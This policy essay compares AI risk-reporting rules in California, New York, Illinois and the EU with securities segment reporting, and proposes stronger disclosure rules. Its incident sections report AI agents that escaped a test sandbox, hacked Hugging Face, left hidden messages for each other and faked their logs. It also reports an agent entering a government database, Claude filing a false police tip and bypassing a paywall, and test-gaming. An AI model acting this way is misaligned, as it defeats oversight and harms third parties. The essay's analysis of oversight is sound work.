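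The AI Office is also much more powerful than its American counterparts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The EU can fine a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The EU recently postponed parts of the AI Act, but the postponements Xinhua lists concern high-risk uses of AI rather than general-purpose models.

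### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, but Congress has not passed a law that overrides it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws up to late November 2026 were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

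The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June the two proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the three state laws. In November, Trahan instead proposed a "floor", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, and it's unclear who. The decision could be difficult if, for example, a state had a shorter deadline for incident reports but a narrower definition of an incident.

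The case for a single federal law depends partly on how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they already amount to a national standard in practice. The reporting duties do seem largely harmonized, since whole paragraphs are identical, with the Illinois audit as the largest exception.

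### The developer writes the framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the risks of using models internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and then comply with its own description. The law doesn't set capability thresholds or require particular tests.

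This resembles the management approach in segment reporting, where the company's own choices also determine what outsiders see. The argument for it is also similar. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, points out that developers hold much of the relevant expertise. Lawmakers who respond too early may also entrench rules that don't work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

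ASC 280 is tighter, however, because a chief executive can't remove figures from the internal reports she uses without losing them herself. An AI developer can write one framework for the law and keep a stricter one for its own decisions, so it loses nothing by making the legal version weak. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal purposes, although this doesn't prove they meant to weaken their obligations.

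The fines also give developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test for biological risk every month, and another promises to test "at appropriate intervals". If both skip a month, only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though it probably tests more often over the year.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Under segment rules, a company that reorganises its segments must normally restate earlier years on the new basis, but AI developers have no similar duty. If a developer raises its threshold for "high" cyber risk and then rates its next model "medium", readers can't tell whether the model is safer than the last one or the developer has only changed the scale. Requiring the developer to rate the previous model on the new scale as well would let readers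 compare the two.

The other laws reduce this freedom to different degrees. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and its new office can write rules defining that phrase. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The audit checks the developer's honesty more than the strength of its framework, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak one.

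The European Code comes closest to setting a standard for the quality of developers' methods. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. "State of the art" leaves much room for disagreement, but it is a standard from outside the company. SB 53 sets no such standard and only requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

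### Which models need a report?

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but it doesn't define "substantially modified." Instead, the developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

ASC 280 leaves companies much less discretion than SB 53 does. Management can influence which units count as operating segments, but it must report any segment that reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for which models it covers, but not for which changes to a covered model require a new report.

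The missing number matters because developers update their models often. Suppose a framework defines an update as substantial if it raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by at least 10 points, and each monthly update adds 5. If the developer compares each version with the one before it, no update will count as substantial, although the score will have risen by 60 points after a year. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, every second update will need a report. The law's wording allows both methods, and a reader who doesn't study the framework may not notice which one the developer chose.

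When a report is due also depends on what counts as deploying a model. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore use a powerful model throughout its own company for months without publishing a report on it. Accountants abandoned a similar rule in 1997. SFAS 14 covered only units that sold mainly to outside customers, while the current rules also count sales within the company. Today, the Labs unit could be a reportable segment even if it supplied only Cloud and Models.

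### Summaries and redactions

For each model, a large developer must publish "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to disclose what they concluded.

SB 53 lets developers aggregate results in these summaries with few conditions. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control, but the law doesn't clearly require a separate result for each. A developer might therefore try to comply with a paragraph that describes several groups of tests and concludes that the overall risk is low. ASC 280 limits aggregation to similar segments and requires a reconciliation with the total. SB 53 has neither condition and doesn't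 require a list of the tests behind a summary.

Illinois makes a small improvement by requiring the summaries in a machine-readable format. This would make it easier to compare many reports, but it wouldn't help when a developer leaves out a failure rate.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect public safety, national security, or its own trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. The developer must explain each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

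The AI disclosure rules let companies withhold more kinds of information than ASC 280 does, but they are stricter about how companies withhold it. Under ASC 280, a company can't openly omit its dental equipment margin, but it can combine the dental unit with its bicycle unit without telling readers that anything is missing. When an AI developer redacts something, readers can at least see where to ask questions.

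But the duty to explain redactions applies only to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer that never puts a bad result in its summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to justify the omission. If California enforces the redaction rules strictly but accepts very short summaries, developers will have a reason to write less rather than redact more. The studies of segment reporting suggest that some would, since companies that gave the expected number of line items sometimes obscured the differences between their segments instead.

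Developers don't need approval before they redact information. SB 53 also doesn't specify when, or to whom, they must hand over the unredacted version. The state attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

In Illinois, the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act, although perhaps only on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The developer then publishes a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general have a right only to the redacted report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who can compare what the developer knew with what it told the public, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act tries to limit this conflict of interest by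 banning financial stakes between the two and payments that depend on the audit's result. Financial auditors have a similar conflict, because the companies they audit pay them.

### Who decides when to report internal use?

Public reports don't have to cover models that a developer uses only internally, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use. The summary is due every three months by default. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, and doesn't need its consent.

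A listed US company can't choose its reporting dates in this way, and it must include segment figures in its quarterly reports. SB 53 is looser, even though both rules normally require a report every three months. The schedule matters because the most dangerous period may be short. If a developer files a summary on 1 January and staff start using a much stronger model on 2 January, Cal OES might not hear about the new model until April. On a six-month schedule, it might not hear until July, by which time the developer may have released the model or used it to help build the next one.

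New York is stricter, because a developer there can request a different schedule but the state's new office has to agree to it. The Illinois text also mentions agreement by the state's agency, but the sentence is badly worded, and a developer could argue that the agency only has to agree to updates to the schedule.

The word "any" gives developers another choice, because a developer that hasn't assessed a model has nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't say how often it must assess these risks or for which models. A developer could therefore gain by promising few assessments, much as companies in the disclosure models can gain by committing not to learn bad news. The management approach has the same weakness, because it doesn't require companies to report figures that top management doesn't receive.

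### Which incidents count?

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

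If a spy copied a developer's most powerful model, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the first category until somebody was hurt, which would be too late for the report to prevent that harm. A model that escaped and damaged another company's computers wouldn't fall under the third category if nobody was injured. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 therefore might not count unless it met the conditions for deception.

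Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, but the developer must judge whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk and decide how to classify the tests it was running at the time. If a model tricks its monitors during a cybersecurity exercise, the developer could argue that the exercise was designed to elicit such behaviour, or at least that the case is unclear.

New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their shorter 72-hour deadline only speeds up reports of the same few events. In California the countdown starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, while in the other two states it can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer can delay a discovery by continuing to investigate, but would find it harder to deny knowing facts that are already in staff emails.

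The AI Act defines "serious incidents" more broadly, including serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights.

Segment reporting has no exact counterpart to an incident report, but its size tests similarly separate what a company must report from what it can leave out. These tests leave less room for choice because they use amounts that the company has already recorded. An $80 million loss can make the Models segment reportable before it endangers the whole company. In most cases, SB 53 requires an incident report only after an injury, although near misses are more common than catastrophes and regulators would learn more from them about what might go wrong.

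SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time in its section on whistleblowers. This broader definition also includes unauthorized access to model weights that leads to property damage or loss. It helps determine which employees the section protects, but it doesn't require developers to report more incidents.

### What AI law has that ASC 280 lacks

A segment report is public, so a company can't give the regulator a figure without also giving it to rivals. The AI laws create confidential channels for information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. A developer that honestly fears its competitors therefore has less reason to withhold facts from the authorities. But customers and investors can't react to a confidential report. From January 2027, California will publish only an annual, anonymised and aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed. New York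 will follow in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, these accounts may have to be very vague to keep the developers anonymous.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. In theory, this should discourage developers from hiding bad test results, because insiders are more likely to reveal them. Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with directors every quarter. In California, if an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

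These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. New York's act has no whistleblower section. Gao reports that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. ASC 280 has no whistleblower protections because it is an accounting standard, but other US laws protect people who report fraud at listed companies.

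All three states also ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the required reports, so it could apply to a blog post or a letter to Congress. US securities law has long banned misleading statements to investors, but a developer could mislead the public about a danger without affecting its share price.

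The ban gives developers some reason to be careful even with statements that outsiders can't check, such as a claim that the overall risk is low. If internal messages showed that the developer's own safety team thought the risk was high, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The developer could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which the law accepts as a defence. Vague wording makes that defence easier, because a court can reasonably read "low" in several ways.

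## What has compulsory reporting revealed about AI risk so far?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public learned about that year's most serious AI incidents mainly from a hacked company, developers' voluntary reports and an investigation by the state's attorney general. Developers' incident reports to the state under SB 53 are confidential, and California won't publish even an anonymised summary of them before January 2027. Until then, outsiders can judge the law only by what developers have published under it and what officials have said about what remains confidential.

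### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the company's legal duties, is fairly specific. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. If readers had known every model's tier for each danger, they could have compared each release with the last.

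In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of the four dangers.

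OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and published the results, including the highest possible rating for Astra's cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project pointed out that that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that worried people most after that summer's incidents. In its reply, OpenAI also didn't explain why it created a second scale and then published nothing on it.

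The allegation has had no public outcome. Even if it were upheld, OpenAI would pay little, since fines for three violations could total at most $3 million.

Even with a law in force, outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and left them out of its system cards or never assigned them. Readers in the disclosure models face the same kind of uncertainty. The first possibility would raise the question of whether OpenAI properly summarised its risk assessments, and the second whether it followed its own framework.

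OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the report it published with the model.

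OpenAI wrote the rule, then decided what it meant just as a strict reading would have become burdensome. We would expect this if reports are vaguest near a threshold that is burdensome to cross, although the original wording may have been careless rather than strategic.

The two disputes show how SB 53 can reward developers that promise little. OpenAI could defend itself in February because the wording was unclear, but in September its critics could base a complaint on a clear promise.

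### Why developers did not have to report the summer's intrusions

In July, agents based on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

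KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The agents had not caused the physical or catastrophic harm that most of the law's incident categories require. The law also excludes some behaviour during safety evaluations, and OpenAI had been running one to measure how well its models could hack. For that evaluation, it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

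The second reason is less convincing. The exclusion in the deception category covers tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The attack might still fall outside the category if it didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk, though that is a matter of judgement. Snow's quoted remarks don't make clear which condition he thought was missing.

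Lawmakers added the harm requirement to SB 53 in a late amendment, which limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Other late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal models confidential. Under the earlier, wider categories, the state might have received a report on the attack, though a confidential one.

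State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim, and nobody can test it, but the audits would at least have given an outsider a reason to look at OpenAI's testing before July. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

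The public learned of the attack because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own testing several days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and the restriction prevented the groups from determining what it knew then. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to an undisclosed incident in May, in which they hijacked a German website.

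### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident at Anthropic shows that a shorter deadline might not have helped. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

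Nobody was hurt, so the false tip almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even if it had been, Anthropic would have had 15 days to report it after discovering it. Except in emergencies, the report would have gone to an office in California, and SB 53 does not generally require a developer to tell the victim.

Many of the year's recorded incidents fall into the same gap. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four campaign groups against five developers, lists several other cases. In one, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. In another, Claude got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. As far as the public knows, neither caused the physical harm that would have made a report compulsory.

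### California turns to older laws

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained more information by investigating. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

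That number depends on what counts as losing control and on whether an attack by 700 agents is one event or many, so a second developer could report 20 or 800 for the same year without behaving any differently. Still, it gives readers some idea of how many incidents there were beyond the few they had heard about.

According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026) that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on either account. But if a subpoena produces mostly redacted documents, a developer's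 short summary for Cal OES is unlikely to contain much that the developer would rather hide.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. Either way, Bonta had laws he could use without a reportable incident or a developer breaching its framework.

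This is close to what critics had predicted. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

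Newsom's administration has since conceded part of the argument. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set standards, compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting. Most would need new legislation.

Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to SB 53 in their November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They call it "a critical first step" whose purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, but write that California still has to build up independent evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Their report is more a guide to implementing the law than an audit of compliance, and some of the people who worked on it have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. Judged by the evidence it produced, SB 53 had a weak first year, and the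 most useful facts about the summer's incidents came through other channels.

There is even less public evidence from Europe. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, and developers send it their detailed reports in confidence. But the European rules apparently shaped the commitments in OpenAI's public framework, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and covers the four risks that the European Code of Practice tells signatories to assess. One of these is harmful manipulation, a category that California's SB 53 doesn't require.

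### What 1,901 incidents show about securities filings

American securities law offers a longer record of compulsory reporting. The risk factors in a listed company's annual report are public, and investors can sue over misleading ones. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had used their risk factors to warn about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

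The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used two language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. A human coder who checked samples agreed closely with the main model. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after, the researchers checked whether its risk factors covered that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next report did.

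| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how the test works. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or afterwards.

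The test is lenient because a match requires only the right type of risk. In a sample of valid matches, almost half rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The researchers therefore treat the share of incidents that companies disclosed, about half, as an upper limit. Using seven broader categories instead of 24 would have lowered the share never disclosed, but only to 42%.

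Companies rarely made specific changes to their reports after an AI incident. When they had already disclosed the type of risk, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of all cases. A company gives investors no new information if it warns that its AI "may" cause harm and then repeats the same warning after the harm has happened.

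Coverage has improved a great deal for some kinds of harm and hardly at all for others.

| Kind of harm | Earlier share that companies never disclosed | Recent share |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as false answers or security flaws | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Damage to society, such as disinformation or concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

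The last row could simply reflect which companies had such incidents, so the researchers compared different types of harm within the same companies. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and for none of its harms to society. Microsoft's figures were 60% and 0%.

### What investors don't need to know

Companies must disclose a risk if it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that harm to other people therefore appears in the filings mainly when it could cost the company money. For example, people who suffer discrimination can complain or sue, but no particular person can sue over a less reliable supply of news.

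The study observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so it can't rule out that companies wrongly omitted some material risks. The contrast between the rows still suggests that liability matters, as do the fraud figures. Companies never disclosed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers misusing a platform that was largely shielded from liability.

Materiality also depends on size, as the 10% tests for segments do. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only eight of 150 incidents. An injury to one warehouse worker may be too small to matter to someone valuing the whole company.

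Because of limited liability, shareholders would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe that cost more than their company was worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $100 million a year. Investors who care only about their own money would therefore ignore at least nine tenths of the expected damage, however well the developer described the risk.

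### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk report

The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and amended its prospectus (Form S-1) on 10 November. In their complaint, the campaign groups quote a warning from the prospectus that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" may be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

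In August the same company had said in its risk report that catastrophic risk from its models was low. The two statements are consistent, because one is about how bad a catastrophe could be and the other is about how likely it is. But someone who read only one of them would get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

The difference fits each document's purpose. A company selling shares can face lawsuits over a risk it failed to mention, so it has reason to describe the worst case. A developer writing a risk report has to justify continuing to train and use its models, so it has reason to stress that the worst case is unlikely. The prospectus also presents the catastrophe as a cost that Anthropic might be unable to insure, which is what matters to a shareholder. The August report gives more attention to how Anthropic's models might cause harm and where its safeguards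 had failed.

Even a reader with both documents can't calculate an expected loss. If "low" means a one in 1,000 chance each year, a $1 trillion accident has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but if it means one in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million a year.

The campaign groups quote the insurance warning as evidence against Anthropic, along with its chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". If a court accepts such statements as evidence, companies will have more to lose by being candid about catastrophic risk.

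### How vague were the compulsory reports?

Securities filings fit the prediction that companies will write safe generalities when they must cover a subject but have no standard for precision. Figures cited by Allmendinger and colleagues show that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Something similar had happened with cybersecurity. Companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include a warning regardless of their exposure. When nearly every company gives the same warning, readers can't use it to identify the companies in danger.

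The record under SB 53 fits the theory less well. We expected developers to mention every required subject in bland terms, but OpenAI wrote a precise framework and then omitted the ratings it described. Its "critical" rating for Astra was specific and alarming, though the rating also showed customers that the model was very capable. The February dispute, in which OpenAI relied on unclear wording to avoid extra safeguards, fits the theory better. But most of this evidence comes from one developer, and the Midas Project looks for broken promises, so it wouldn't have publicised the ones that companies kept.

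### Law, public pressure or more capable models?

It is too early to tell how SB 53 affected what developers disclosed or withheld in 2026. Researchers who studied SFAS 131 could compare companies that had to change their reported segments with companies that didn't. SB 53 applied to all the largest American developers on the same day, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, but they are a poor comparison because they also have fewer staff and usually weaker models.

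Public pressure rose during the same months. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, whatever the law required. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and members of Congress demanded records. Anthropic had published safety reports for years before California required any.

The models also changed between 2024 and 2026. A developer in 2024 had no swarm of agents capable of breaking into another company, so its silence about such attacks can't serve as a baseline for measuring openness in 2026. Changes in securities filings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the researchers think this points to a shared shock rather than any single rule.

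The law may also have had effects that outsiders can't see. A developer that feared a fine for misleading statements might have removed an exaggerated claim from a system card, or run a test it would otherwise have skipped. When Cal OES publishes its first summary of incidents in 2027, even the total will be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that no incident met the threshold, that developers failed to notice some, or that they noticed some and didn't report them.

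## Which reporting rules does the evidence support for AI risk?

The segment studies and the first year of SB 53 suggest seven rules for reports on AI risk. The table grades each rule by its main support. "Evidence" means researchers have measured what companies did under a similar rule, or without one. "Theory" means economic models predict the rule would help, and "analogy" means the rule resembles a practice elsewhere whose effect is hard to measure. Even the evidence comes almost entirely from ordinary companies, so applying it to AI developers always requires some analogy.

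| Rule | Grade | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| List every large model, including internal ones, and match each to a report | Evidence | Companies revealed hidden businesses when SFAS 131 changed the unit of reporting |
| Require a minimum set of facts, whether or not management reviews them | Evidence | Most multinationals stopped reporting earnings by region once they could |
| Send the regulator the papers behind each major decision | Analogy | The management approach in segment reporting |
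| Fix scales and thresholds in advance | Theory | Models of vague reporting, with mixed support from experiments |
| State which tests nobody ran | Theory | Models in which silent companies may have nothing to disclose |
| Give the regulator the full text and explain redactions in public | Evidence | Studies of competitive harm and of redacted contracts |
| Have outsiders check the reports | Analogy | SEC letters, plus a few reviews by METR |

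### Which models and which facts?

SB 53 leaves developers to decide which modified models need a new report. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that anyone can write a good general definition of a new model, because developers fine-tune models, combine them and build software around them. A definition that covered every small change would be unworkable, and a narrower one could miss important changes. They suggest that large developers instead report at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to bring a big gain in capability or a serious new risk.

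Every quarter, a developer would then list each model above a certain size that it uses, and any smaller model that does sensitive work such as training other models. It would name the report that covers each model, and near-identical versions could share a report. Charnock and colleagues also favour a separate report on internal use at least every 90 days. A system card for a new product can easily leave out internal work unrelated to that product.

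Segment figures have to add up to a consolidated total. Nobody can add up a developer's risks, but an auditor can add up the computing that the developer uses to run its models. If the listed models account for 97% of it, the auditor can ask about the other 3%. This would expose a large missing model but not a small dangerous one, and small models can be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which in 2024 beat many much larger models at coding.

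Listing models separately can also hide dangers that arise from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass its own tests, so developers should also list the models that work together and test the combination.

The rules must also specify what to report about each model. The management approach relies on executives needing the figures themselves, but a developer can sell a model without running a safety test. A required minimum would remove the option to skip tests. The requirement should apply regardless of what the developer finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

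Charnock and colleagues pick out four facts about internal models that they think would be useful and fairly harmless to disclose:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and how it would respond;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards it uses;
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

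Only the last of these requires a number, so a developer could answer the rest with a few uninformative paragraphs. A minimum list should also include scores on dangerous-capability tests and the failure rates of safeguards. Overseers need both, and rivals would learn little from them once a model is on sale.

### The papers behind the decision

A developer's board or safety committee reads briefing papers before it approves a release or lets staff use a powerful new model. If the regulator received the same papers, it could compare them with the public report. It would then be awkward for a developer to tell the public that a risk was "low" when its own committee had read that the risk was uncertain and rising.

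Once staff know that the regulator will read the committee's papers, they may write them for the regulator and pass on the bad news in conversation. Christine Botosan saw the same problem in the 2023 segment amendment, though the segment studies don't show how often this happens in companies. Charnock and colleagues also repeat METR's warning that developers may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find.

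The regulator could check whether the committee saw the important results by asking for the test records behind a sample of its papers. The developer could also file written objections from staff who disagreed with a decision. It would have to report the minimum facts whether or not they appeared in the committee's papers, so it would gain less by leaving one out. The papers should go to the regulator in confidence, because publication would give staff an even stronger reason to write nothing down.

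### Fixed scales and missing tests

When nobody can check a developer's statement, the most reassuring category covers the widest range of risk, so models labeled "low risk" may be very different. A regulator can narrow that category by fixing the test, the scale and the thresholds before the developer knows its results. Developers should publish the score as well as the category, because those scoring just above a threshold have the most to gain from fudging the category. If the scale changes, they should also rate the previous model on the new scale.

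The experiments described earlier gave only mixed support to rules that demand precision. Developers also have an incentive to train for fixed tests. Suppose a model completes 55% of a regulator's published cyberattack tasks. The developer trains it to refuse anything that resembles those tasks, and the score falls to 25%, although a skilled attacker gets almost as much help as before. An outside tester could keep some tasks secret and publish separate scores for the secret and published tasks. If the model completed 50% of the secret tasks, readers would know not to trust the 25% score.

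Averages can also mislead. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those failures out. Developers should therefore describe their worst failures, to the regulator alone if necessary.

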